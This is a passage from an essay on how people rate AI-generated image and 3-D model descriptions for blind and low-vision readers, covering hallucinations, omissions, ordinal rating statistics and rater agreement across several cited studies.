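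- **Touch and sound.** Another felt the packaging of a supposed ice pop and recognised corn on the cob.
- **Other people.** An app reported a vending machine in a school staff room, which seemed odd, so a teacher asked a colleague and learned that it was right.
- **Other devices.** One participant called the phone number that an app had read out as his or her own extension, and reached the school counsellor.

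All of these checks need something besides the description, such as a memory, an object within reach or a helpful colleague. A blind programmer working with a new 3-D model on a computer may have none of them. Asking a second app doesn't always help. One participant photographed a room, and one app reported a clock where the other reported a hat. The disagreement showed that something was wrong, but not which app, if either, was right.

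A plausible error gives the reader no reason to check. One user's app read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of 1 October, when the date was 10 January. Omissions are at least as hard to catch. The same user found that the app read out the questions on a form but didn't mention the blank spaces for answers, so the output gave no sign that there was anything to fill in.

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) found that blind participants using an app to identify objects noticed only half of its errors. They did no better when they repeated the task. The objects were everyday groceries that participants could hold, so errors about an object on a screen are probably harder to find.

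### What blind people need from product captions

The survey by Garg, Tang and colleagues shows which errors BLV people notice in daily life. It covered 86 people in the United States who use AI to identify packaged products. They rated how often they encountered five kinds of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently).

| Error | Average frequency |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate, but missing critical information | 3.82 |
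| Only partially correct | 3.32 |
| Not accurate | 3.24 |
| Contains extra, incorrect details | 3.01 |
| Completely made up | 2.66 |

Omissions came first and complete inventions last. One respondent wanted to know the colour of a lipstick, but the description gave every detail except the colour. Another needed to tell pork chops from neck bones and learned only that the package contained meat, a description that a sighted rater might consider good enough.

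But the ranking shows how often people noticed each error, which may differ from how often it occurred. Someone who wants to know a lipstick's colour notices immediately if the description omits it, but may never find out that a convincing product name is false. More than half the respondents said they rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person. The respondent whose app identified canned pears as peaches has a husband who is very allergic to peaches. Another used the wrong variety of a lotion and didn't notice the white film it left until someone mentioned it.

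The researchers used these answers to decide that a correct caption must give the type of product, the brand and the variety, without major errors, so "a can of beans" wasn't enough. They tested four VLMs on 1,859 photographs taken by blind people. Many were blurred, rotated or badly framed, but people could still recognise the product in all of them.

GPT-4.1 captioned 98.5% of the products correctly in the 729 clear photographs but only 74.9% in the 1,130 poor ones, so its error rate was about 17 times as high on the poor photographs. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.7% to 71.7%, and described one can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. A test that used only clear photographs would have suggested that GPT-4.1 had almost no trouble with products. Newer VLMs have since replaced both models and may handle poor photographs better. These percentages don't show whether omissions or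 inventions were more common, because either could make a caption count as wrong.

### What sighted raters are still needed for

Garg, Tang and colleagues are all sighted, as are the four researchers who judged the 7,436 captions. The four first scored the same 200 captions and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.859). Blind and low-vision respondents had established what a caption needed to contain, but only someone who could see the image could judge whether a blurred can held kidney beans or strawberries.

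Kim and colleagues' test has the same requirement. Suppose a description mentions a padlock that the toolbox doesn't have. A blind participant could add the padlock to a clay replica, feel sure about it, and propose a sensible change that leaves room for it. The mistake would be found only when someone compared the replica with the toolbox. In the study, sighted people made that comparison and also checked the scripts beforehand.

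Sighted people do have some sense of what BLV readers want. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022), 16 BLV and 59 sighted people rated the same 68 descriptions of pictures in Wikipedia articles. The sighted people answered both before and after seeing each picture. The two groups' average ratings were correlated on every question, including overall quality and the relevance of the details. However, the descriptions ranged from very poor to very good, which makes agreement easier.

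BLV people tended to prefer longer descriptions, while sighted people's ratings had no relation to length. A sighted panel could therefore undervalue detail that BLV readers want. But the BLV raters couldn't check whether the extra detail was true, so they might also have preferred descriptions made longer by invented detail. Kreiss and colleagues treat BLV ratings as the main evidence of what readers need and use sighted ratings to help determine whether a description is true. *ContextRef* (2023), a later study of automatic measures, gives more weight to the ratings that sighted people made after seeing the picture, partly because they couldn't judge a description's truth before then.

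Other researchers divide the work in a similar way. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, 2024), 12 blind and low-vision (BLV) people rated descriptions for plausibility. A reader can judge plausibility without seeing the picture, but a plausible description can still be false. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), BLV users scored their satisfaction and trust, and researchers scored accuracy.

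Blind people could take on more of this work when the objects are 3-D models, because the models can be printed and held. A blind rater with a printed toolbox could feel that it has no padlock, count the latches and find the rubber feet. Blind raters could check shapes, counts and positions directly in this way, though colours and very fine details would still need a sighted rater. They might also have a better idea of which missing features another blind designer would need.

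## Does an average rating show how many errors there are?

Readers usually can't convert a mean rating, such as *A11yShape*'s 4.52 for avoiding hallucinations, into even a rough number of errors per description. The first problem is the numbers on the scale.

### Unequal steps

Ratings from 1 to 5 are *ordinal*, which means they have an order but, as the blog post *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) puts it, "nothing more". Higher ratings are better, but the step from 4 to 5 may be much smaller than the step from 2 to 3. An average treats these steps as equal.

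Suppose a rater gives a description a 5 if she finds no inventions, a 4 for one, a 3 for two or three, a 2 for four to six, and a 1 for more. She gives a 4 to all ten descriptions from one VLM, so its average is 4.0 and she has found ten inventions. She gives another VLM seven 5s and three 2s, so its average is higher, at 4.1, even though she has found more inventions, between 12 and 18.

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that treating ordinal ratings as ordinary measurements can lead researchers to detect differences that don't exist, miss real ones and even reverse the order of two groups. With real ratings of two films, this approach put one film ahead, while a model designed for ordinal data put the other ahead and fitted the ratings much better. Liddell and Kruschke looked at 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data, and all 68 treated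 the data as ordinary measurements, according to the workshop notes *Ordinal Models*.

The alternative they tested is an *ordered-probit* model. It assumes that raters' impressions fall on a continuous scale, which four cut-off points divide into the five ratings. The analyst estimates the average impression and how much impressions vary, without assuming that the cut-offs are evenly spaced.

A reversal can happen even when they are. Suppose the cut-offs are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and raters form these made-up impressions of two VLMs:

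| | VLM A | VLM B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average impression | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Standard deviation of impressions | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Ratings of 5 | 60% | 58% |
| Ratings of 4 | 17% | 41% |
| Ratings of 3 | 12% | 1% |
| Ratings of 2 or 1 | 11% | 0% |
| **Mean rating** | **4.23** | **4.57** |

VLM A makes a better impression on average but gets a lower mean rating. Every impression above 4.5 becomes a rating of 5, so A's best descriptions earn no extra points, while its worst still lower its mean. A blind reader might still prefer B because about one in ten of A's descriptions is bad. That is a reason to look at the worst ratings, which the mean doesn't show.

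### When an average is good enough

Some researchers defend averaging. The blog post *Ordinal Models Likert Scale Data* (2019) cites Carifio and Perla, Norman, and Harpe as recommending methods that treat the points as evenly spaced. They argue, largely on practical grounds, that methods based on means usually lead to the right conclusion even when the data don't meet all the assumptions.

We can check whether the ranking of two VLMs by average rating depends on the spacing between the five points of the scale. Say one VLM's ratings are 60% 5s, 30% 4s and 10% 3s, and another's are 40% 5s, 40% 4s, 15% 3s and 5% 2s. The first has a larger share of 5s, of ratings of 4 or above, and of ratings of 3 or above. It will have the higher average whatever numbers we assign to the five points, as long as higher ratings get higher numbers. The spacing can affect the ranking only when one VLM has the larger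 share at or above one point and the other has the larger share at or above a different point, as with A and B in the table above.

Average ratings can be stable even when individual raters disagree, as in Minni and colleagues' experiment. A developer who only wants to know which of several captions people rate highest can therefore often rely on the averages.

Where the spacing does matter, researchers can use a test based only on the order of the ratings, though according to *Ordinal Models*, such tests underestimate the information in the data. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on fitting ordinal models in R, a free statistics program, so most research groups can do the more careful analysis. It would make comparisons between VLMs more reliable, but it wouldn't give the number of errors. An ordered-probit model estimates how good the descriptions seemed to the raters, and two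 raters can have the same impression of a description after noticing different numbers of mistakes.

### The same mean from two panels

In this illustration with made-up counts, each panel has given 120 ratings for avoidance of hallucinations, as fifteen people would by rating eight descriptions each.

| Rating | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (excellent) | 78 | 74 |
| 4 | 28 | 38 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 |
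| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 (poor) | 0 | 2 |
| **Mean** | **4.52** | **4.52** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.74** | **0.74** |

Both panels match the mean and standard deviation in *A11yShape*, but only the second contains two ratings of "poor". The standard deviation therefore doesn't distinguish the panels here, although reporting it with the mean is good practice.

The number of errors behind these ratings depends on how many errors each point stands for. If a 4 means the rater noticed one invention, a 3 means two, a 2 means four and a 1 means eight, then Panel 1's ratings add up to 60 noticed inventions and Panel 2's to 66. If ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead mean one, four, seven and ten inventions, the totals are 90 for Panel 1 and 82 for Panel 2. Panel 1's mean of 4.52 can therefore represent 60 noticed inventions or 90, and either panel can have the higher total.

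The two ratings of "poor" (1) deserve the most attention because they may come from the only two people who noticed that the toolbox has no padlock, though they could also be careless clicks. If both were for the same description and the other 13 raters gave it a 5, its mean would be 4.47, almost the same as the overall mean, and it would look ordinary in a table of the eight descriptions' means. A chart of all 120 ratings would show the two 1s but not whether they were for the same description.

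Researchers should therefore publish the full distribution of scores for each description on each scale. They should also print the worst-rated descriptions, including any that got a very low score from only one or two people, so that readers can check them against the object. For eight descriptions and five scales, the distributions need a table of 40 rows, which fits easily in an appendix.

### How many errors, and how bad

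A single score also combines the number of errors with their seriousness. A 3 could mean that the rater found one imaginary padlock or several slightly wrong colours. This is partly deliberate, since one argument for using human raters is that they can weigh errors. But nobody can separate the two afterwards, and a developer may need to know whether a score reflects one serious error or several minor ones.

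In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained an older VLM to invent less, using existing feedback on the kind of mistakes it makes. The feedback labels each hallucination as minor, moderate or major, which count as 1, 2 and 3. The researchers score a whole response by averaging the severity of its hallucinations, so the score doesn't show how many there are.

Three descriptions of the toolbox show the effect:

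| Invented features | Number | Average severity | Total severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One major | 1 | 3.0 | 3 |
| One major and five minor | 6 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Three minor | 3 | 1.0 | 3 |

The second description contains all the errors in the first plus five more, yet its average severity is less than half as high. Adding up the severities fixes that problem but makes the first and third descriptions look equally bad, which they may not be. The simplest solution is to report the number of minor, moderate and major errors and let readers weigh them.

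The severity labels need checking. Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge that their scale isn't "a calibrated real-world risk measure" and that they report no independent human audit. Their results also don't show much benefit from using the scale in training. On one measure of hallucination, where lower is better, the VLM's score fell from 35.9 to 25.2 after ordinary training and to between 25.1 and 26.9 after three kinds of severity-aware training. Two of those three also changed the training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of severity scores.

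Severity also depends on the reader. Describing canned peaches as pears is a moderate error for most people but a dangerous one if someone in the household is allergic to peaches. A rater who knows nothing about the reader can only guess at the consequences, whether she scores each error or the whole description.

### When almost everything gets a 5

Average ratings become less informative as VLMs improve, because a description can't score higher than 5 (a *ceiling effect*). Suppose an older VLM invents something in 10% of its descriptions and a newer one in 2%. If raters give a 3 to every description with an invention and a 5 to the rest, the older VLM averages 4.80 and the newer one 4.96. The newer VLM's error rate is five times lower, but its average is only 0.16 points higher. One strict rater who never gives a 5 could hide a difference that small, but counting the descriptions with inventions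 would still show the drop from 10% to 2%.

Murlidaran and Eckstein found hardly any hallucinations in the one-sentence descriptions by the five newer models they tested, so a panel rating how well those sentences avoided hallucinations would have had little reason to lower a score. Longer descriptions and harder objects would give the ratings more room to differ.

A model with a high average score can also be inconsistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the lowest scored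 80.5%.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong in a trial, so the figures aren't typical error rates. Each question also has a single correct answer, unlike a request to describe an object.

If a VLM describes each feature correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 features of an object right only about 54% of the time. To measure inconsistency like the changing counts that bothered P4 in the A11yShape study, researchers would need to generate several descriptions of each object and report how often none of them contains an invented feature.

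### Confident writing

Everything so far assumes that raters notice errors and lower their ratings accordingly, but this may depend on how the text is written. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by several language models. The researchers instructed the models to respond either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, marked whether each response contained various kinds of error. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

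The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive responses. The researchers' own check found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious ones contained more. The cautious responses probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

A separate group rated the responses for overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third group rated how assertive they were. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Confident wording may raise scores, or good answers may simply sound more confident. The correlation would still worry anyone who uses overall ratings to measure accuracy, especially since factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals to answer did.

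Hosking and colleagues also found that a bad impression of one quality can affect scores for another. They paired some responses with requests the model had not been answering, and told crowdworkers to judge the facts regardless of the request. The mismatch made the responses irrelevant but no less accurate, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them. Similarly, a rater who finds a description of a toolbox rambling might give it a 4 for hallucinations without having found any.

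A friendly tone may have a similar effect to a confident one. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University news article). Tools for checking the information made people more sceptical.

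Neither study tested image descriptions, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect there. Checking a fact in a news summary can mean searching for it elsewhere, while a rater with six pictures of a toolbox only has to look for the padlock. Hosking and colleagues also suggest that trained raters would be less easily misled than crowdworkers. But a long description of a complicated object takes effort to check, and tired raters may start to trust whatever sounds precise. "A brass padlock secures the front latch" could then score better than "there may be a padlock at the front", although both are wrong and the second at least signals uncertainty.

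### Planting a known number of errors

By planting different numbers of errors in descriptions, researchers could test both whether raters notice errors and how ratings change as errors increase. For inventions, they would start with descriptions that several careful people had corrected against the object, then make versions with one, two, four and eight planted inventions. Each rater would see only one version per object, since anyone who saw two would spot the differences. The scales, the kind of raters and the rest of the procedure would be the same as in *A11yShape*.

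If the mean rating fell steadily from 5 as the number of inventions rose, readers could use the results to estimate the number of inventions from a mean rating, at least for similar objects and raters. If the mean fell sharply at the first invention and then stayed level, it would indicate whether a description contains inventions but not how many. The researchers could also plant minor and major errors in separate versions, and write the same false claim once confidently and once tentatively, to measure how much severity and wording affect the rating.

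The closest precedent is a text-only study, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), in which 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine text and of text with minor or major hallucinations. Some of them first read a warning that language models can hallucinate. The warning lowered their accuracy ratings for both kinds of hallucinated text but did not significantly change ratings for genuine text. A scale called "avoidance of hallucinations" may also act as a warning. If so, A11yShape's raters were probably more alert to hallucinations than people who only score overall quality.

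Some of the material for a test with images already exists. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of hallucinations written by people. Under its guidelines, annotators should mark only the smallest piece of text that would have to change to make the answer correct. If an answer says "red handle" and the handle is blue, the error is the word "red". This rule gives everyone the same unit for counting planted errors.

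Mistakes that VLMs made on their own would be more realistic than planted ones, but researchers know less precisely how many there are. Saito and colleagues checked 539 labelled sentences from HalDec-Bench and found that 97% of the labels were correct, which is very good for a dataset of its size. But GPT-5 made errors in only 6.5% of its sentences, so if 3% of the labels on those sentences are wrong, labelling mistakes are nearly half as common as GPT-5's errors. Planted errors, such as an imaginary padlock, may be easier to notice than the subtle mistakes of a current VLM. A good compromise would be to collect real VLM errors, have several people confirm each one against the object, and insert the confirmed errors into the corrected descriptions.

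## Can raters notice what a description leaves out?

Adding invented features to descriptions would show how often raters catch inventions, but not how often they notice omissions. To check the claim that a padlock hangs from the front of a toolbox, a rater only has to look there. If the description leaves out the toolbox's rubber feet, she has no cue in the text to look for them. She has to work out what the description should have mentioned, then search the text for each item.

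Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that a reviewer can challenge a written item but must redo the author's work to find a missing one. When they planted additions and omissions in answer keys, language models detected the additions six to seven times as often. *DocLens* (2023), a paper on evaluating medical text, describes the same difficulty for human experts. If people who rate descriptions of objects also have this difficulty, *A11yShape*'s mean rating of 4.11 for completeness is too high relative to its 4.52 for avoiding hallucinations.

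### Learning from what is absent

Psychologists have found a related asymmetry, the *feature-positive effect*. People and animals learn more easily from the presence of a cue than from its absence. In a classroom demonstration from Tufts University's *CONCEPTS*, students see pairs of number patterns and guess which one is correct, with feedback each time. If a certain feature marks the correct pattern, the vast majority learn the rule within ten trials. If the feature's absence marks the correct pattern, they almost certainly won't learn the rule within 20. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986) found the same asymmetry in adults, using a pair of matching letters on a card as the feature.

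This effect applies only partly to raters. The people in those experiments had to discover an unknown rule, while a rater knows from the start that she should look for omissions. The rubber feet are also missing only from the text, so a rater who starts with the pictures and goes through the toolbox part by part can see them and check whether the description mentions them. The effect applies better to a rater who starts with the text, confirms each claim and stops there.

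*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, a paper on consumers, reports that people commonly overlook missing information but notice it more often when they think concretely. Concrete instructions might therefore help raters notice omissions. For example, asking them to name each part of the image and then look for it in the text may work better than asking them to rate the text's completeness.

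### Mistakes and omissions in descriptions of art

The most direct evidence about image descriptions comes from *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an automatic measure of description quality, also called PoSh, and a dataset for testing it, DOCENT. DOCENT contains 1,750 works from the US National Gallery of Art, each with an expert description written for accessibility. Four VLMs from 2024 described 100 of the works, and 24 art history students judged their descriptions.

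Half the students marked the exact words that were wrong in a VLM's description, then the words in the expert description that covered what the VLM's description left out. The other half compared two VLM descriptions of the same artwork and judged which was better on mistakes, on omissions and overall. All the students could see the artwork and the expert description, and they mentally corrected mistakes before judging omissions, as THumB's raters did.

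| Task and measure | Mistakes | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing descriptions: agreement among students (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.509 | 0.409 |
| Comparing descriptions: correlation with an expert | 0.727 | 0.501 |
| Marking words: agreement among students (F1) | 0.612 | 0.773 |
| Marking words: share of the expert's marks that students also made | 0.652 | 0.927 |

The expert was an art historian who writes such descriptions for a museum. Two marks counted as a match if they shared at least half their words.

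Students agreed less about omissions than about mistakes when they compared descriptions, but they agreed more about omissions when they marked words. One likely reason is that comparing descriptions requires students to weigh omissions against each other. If one description leaves out a saint's halo and the other leaves out the town in the background, people can reasonably disagree about which is worse. When marking words, a student only has to check whether the VLM's text covers each item in the expert description.

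The higher F1 for omissions is also partly an artefact of how much text students marked. Even GPT-4o, which had the best coverage of the four VLMs, covered only 50.1% of the expert text, so students marked about half of that text or more as missing. Two people who each marked half the words at random would have a word-level F1 of about 0.5, compared with about 0.05 if they each marked 5%. Mistakes were much rarer than omissions, so raters were less likely to agree on them by chance.

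The correlations with the expert are also uncertain because they rest on 30 tasks, too few to establish that 0.727 and 0.501 differ. In a later test by Ananthram and colleagues, graduate students in language technology compared descriptions from two versions of another VLM. This time agreement was higher for omissions (0.464) than for mistakes (0.235), but only five images had enough judgments to calculate agreement.

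DOCENT therefore doesn't establish that people judge omissions less reliably. It also can't show how many omissions its students would have noticed without the expert description, and *A11yShape*'s raters had no such description.

### Checking without a list

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error more directly in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took notes of medical consultations and removed, added or altered one fact in each. Model judges then scored each flawed note and its correct version against the transcript. Across eight designs, the judges ranked the correct version higher 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

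People may not share models' difficulty in noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues point to an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors had only 80 chances between them to catch an error, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two rates. The result is still a good reason not to assume that human raters fail in the same way as models.

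The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of each kind, though. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. A completeness score could be as trustworthy as a hallucination score and still reflect only half the problems.

For 3-D objects, the closest evidence comes from *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Its labellers looked for defects in 3-D objects that an AI system had generated from short text prompts; they didn't rate descriptions. "Extra geometry" resembles an invented feature, since a labeller can point to the part that shouldn't be there. To report "missing parts", a labeller has to decide what the object in the prompt should have.

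| Labellers | Objects | Agreement on extra geometry (kappa) | Agreement on missing parts (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained vendor staff | 1,006 | 0.441 | 0.198 |
| Two 3-D artists | 129 | 0.566 | 0.380 |

Even the two artists, who had written the labelling rules, agreed less about missing parts. Some of the gap may be statistical, because missing parts were rarer (6% of the 1,006 objects, against 10% for extra geometry) and kappa tends to fall when a defect is rare. Noticing that a cottage has no door is also different from noticing that a description doesn't mention one. But the result fits the idea that people find it harder to agree on absences when nobody has told them what to expect.

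### Which omissions count

A rater who notices every missing feature still has to decide which ones matter. Kreiss and colleagues give the example of a photograph with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. A description of the gazebo's shape and roof works well in a Wikipedia article about gazebos, but in an article about sculpture it leaves out the most important thing in the photograph, the sculpture.

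They tested this by pairing each of 18 images with three articles. When BLV people rated the descriptions, the relevance of the details to the article predicted overall quality about as strongly as how well the reader could imagine the picture (coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42). They cite earlier research that found BLV people want some details, such as facial expressions, everywhere, and others, such as hair colour, only in certain settings. A developer could therefore write one core list of features for an object and add to it for each purpose. For editing, the additions would include the details that Kim and colleagues' participants did not notice were missing until they tried to plan a change.

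Raters also differ in how finely they divide omissions. In DOCENT, the art historian marked far fewer omissions than the students, who tended to mark every attribute of a person the description left out, including skin and nose.

Written rules can reduce such disagreements. When two AI models graded the importance of details in Fox and colleagues' medical notes without a written rubric, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.177). A different pair, using a written rubric on a larger set of details, reached 0.662. The change of models and details may explain some of the improvement, but asking raters about "significant features" without explaining the term is much closer to grading without a rubric.

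A longer description can omit less, but it can also invent more. Ananthram and colleagues trained one VLM to score well on PoSh and compared it with a version that had ordinary training. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favour the PoSh version, that version scored 0.432 for omissions and −0.243 for mistakes, meaning it left out less but got more wrong.

Extra words don't guarantee better coverage, though. Across DOCENT's pairs, the students tended to find more mistakes in the longer description (a correlation of −0.27 between length and the judgment for mistakes). For omissions the correlation was −0.002, so the longer description did no better on coverage. Many of the extra words evidently described things the expert hadn't thought worth mentioning. Studies should therefore tell raters how long a description may be, because judging whether a two-sentence description picks the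 right features is different from judging whether a full page mentions all of them.

### What raters get to see

Raters can't notice that a description omits a part they have never seen, such as the toolbox's tray when the lid is closed in every picture. Zhao and colleagues tested model judges with 84 combinations of camera positions, image types and instructions, and measured how well the judges agreed with people who could rotate and zoom each object. The judges agreed with people about as well when given six views as when given 14. Agreement differed by only about 0.02 between the best and worst camera arrangements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

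Six pictures may still be too few for human raters. The judges may have been unable to use the additional views, which they received packed into a single image. Even GPT-6 Astra, the newest judge, reached only 0.301 for shape defects. The six views also differed from those in *A11yShape*. Four of them showed the object from an oblique angle, with several sides visible at once, whereas *A11yShape* used one view for each side. A peg that sticks out towards the camera looks like a flat disc when seen straight on.

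A rater turning the object on a screen would probably also miss a part sealed inside it. The part would then be missing from the human labels as well as the pictures, so a camera arrangement that revealed it would get no credit.

The judges often reported missing parts where people saw none. On the objects that vendor staff had labelled, a majority of labellers confirmed an average of only 14% of the judges' reports. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether such errors come from the pictures, the judge, the instructions or the human labels. It is similarly unclear why a person gives an incomplete description a 5. They may not have seen the missing feature, may have seen it but not noticed that the text left it out, or may have thought it unimportant.

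Asking raters to list the parts they can see before they read the description would separate the first possibility from the other two. Raters should also be able to rotate the 3-D model on screen, open it and cut it in half. For OpenSCAD models, the code can also show internal parts.

### Agreeing on a list first

Raters could check a description against a list of features instead of searching for omissions unaided. To make the list, several people would examine the toolbox separately, with a stated purpose in mind, and write down what a description should mention. They would then merge their lists and settle disagreements. For each feature on the final list, a rater would record whether the description states it correctly, gets it wrong or leaves it out.

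Studies of text suggest that raters can notice omissions when they know what the text should include. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), ten annotators received the arguments that a system's answer had to present. They agreed more on whether the answer had a coverage error (alpha of 0.73) than on whether it had a hallucination (0.60).

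*Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) had three students check texts that programs generated from small sets of facts. The students labelled each item as mentioned, omitted or distorted, with pairwise kappas from 0.56 to 0.69. They were correcting the output of an automatic detector, which may have raised their agreement. In both studies, raters also received a list of items to check, whereas people describing an object have to write their own.

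Lists also helped Fox and colleagues' model judges. The best ordinary judge flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the correct ones. A judge that first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked each against the note, flagged 36.9% with a similar false alarm rate (6.2%), but still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. Some of the judges that used lists were also worse at catching additions, which makes sense because a list of the toolbox's real features wouldn't include an invented padlock. Human raters would similarly need to make two passes, one through the text for inventions and one through the list for omissions.

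The main drawback of checking descriptions against a list is the time it takes. Marking mistakes and omissions in DOCENT took 18 minutes per description, while comparing two descriptions took 5 minutes. At that pace, 15 people marking eight descriptions each would need 36 hours in total, though most 3-D models would take less time than a crowded painting. Writing the list takes additional time, which DOCENT avoided only because the museum had already published its descriptions. A list is more worthwhile for a benchmark, where researchers can reuse it for every new VLM, than for a single study.

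Experts also leave things out. Fox and colleagues audited 98 medical reference notes written by clinicians and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Raters should therefore be free to add features to the list. Otherwise, an unanticipated detail, like the rainbow in THumB's photograph of a fire hydrant, would never count as an omission.

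### Two toolboxes and one sentence

A fairly simple experiment could show whether raters notice omissions as often as inventions. It needs two toolboxes that are identical except that only one has rubber feet. Their correct descriptions are also identical, except that one includes the sentence "It stands on four rubber feet." If the researchers swap the descriptions, the toolbox with feet gets a description that omits them, and the toolbox without feet gets one that invents them. Both errors involve the same feature and the same sentence, so neither is more conspicuous because of its subject.

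Each rater would see only one of the toolboxes. Only some raters would get a feature list, and some would get six pictures while others could turn the 3-D model. The researchers would repeat the test with other features, including internal ones such as the tray. They would also need ratings of the correct descriptions, because a rater who never gives a 5 for completeness would otherwise seem to notice every omission.

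Suppose that, compared with the correct descriptions, the invented feet lower the hallucination score for 80% of raters, but the missing feet lower the completeness score for only 40%. Completeness scores from panels without a list would then be too high relative to their hallucination scores. If the list raised the 40% to 80%, it would be worth the effort. If raters caught both errors equally often without a list, researchers could skip it and trust the two scores equally for features of that kind.

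## How many raters and descriptions are enough?

Even raters who notice every invention and omission can produce a misleading average if there are too few of them or they rate too few descriptions. *A11yShape* had 15 raters and eight descriptions. A different 15 raters might have been stricter, and a different eight 3-D models might have been harder to describe. How much either change would affect the average depends partly on how closely raters agree.

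### Two measures of agreement

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares how much raters disagree about the same description with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all the scores among the descriptions:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. On an ordered scale, a gap of three points counts for more than a gap of one. Suppose two people rate four descriptions:

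| | Description 1 | Description 2 | Description 3 | Description 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Rater B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The squared gap between the two scores for the same description averages 0.5, while the squared gap between any two of the eight scores, the expected disagreement, averages 3.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/3.43, or 0.85. If both raters had given the last description a 5 instead of a 2, they would agree just as often, but the expected disagreement would fall to 0.43 and alpha to −0.17.

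A panel that rates only good descriptions can have a very low alpha even if its raters never differ by more than a point. This is one reason to also publish the percentage of identical scores, as van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) recommend in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the descriptions. The rest comes from the raters, who differ in strictness and are all a little inconsistent. An intraclass correlation of 0.15 for single ratings means that only 15% of the variation comes from the descriptions. Like alpha, it falls when the descriptions are all about equally good.

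### Ten designers and three flags

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had two groups of five professional designers judge posters, logos and other designs that AI models had generated from written prompts. The designers flagged each image as having no hallucination, a minor one (something that differed from the prompt's intention but was still related to it) or a major one (something unrelated to the prompt). Each group judged 320 images and produced 1,600 flags.

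Alpha was only 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other. Most of the disagreement was about whether an image had a minor hallucination or none, which was the only disagreement on 57% of the images in the first group and 52% in the second. But the designers also differed in how readily they used the most serious flag. One flagged 3% of images as major and another flagged 26%. In a panel of five, replacing the designer who flagged 26% with the one who flagged 3% would lower the panel's rate of major flags by about 4.6 percentage points, when the average rate was only about 10%.

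The designers checked an image against a text, which is the reverse of rating a description. A prompt also leaves many details open, so a designer has to decide whether a flower that nobody asked for belongs on a poster. Someone rating a description only has to check whether the toolbox in the image has a padlock. I therefore expect people to agree more about invented features in descriptions than these designers did. I'm less confident about omissions, which the designers had no separate flag for, because raters also have to decide which missing features matter.

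### From one rater to a panel

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make a panel's average useless, because some of their errors cancel out, as they did in Minni and colleagues' caption study. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from r, the reliability of a single rating:

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A reliability of 0.80 means that if a second panel of the same size rated the same descriptions, the two panels' average ratings would correlate at about 0.80.

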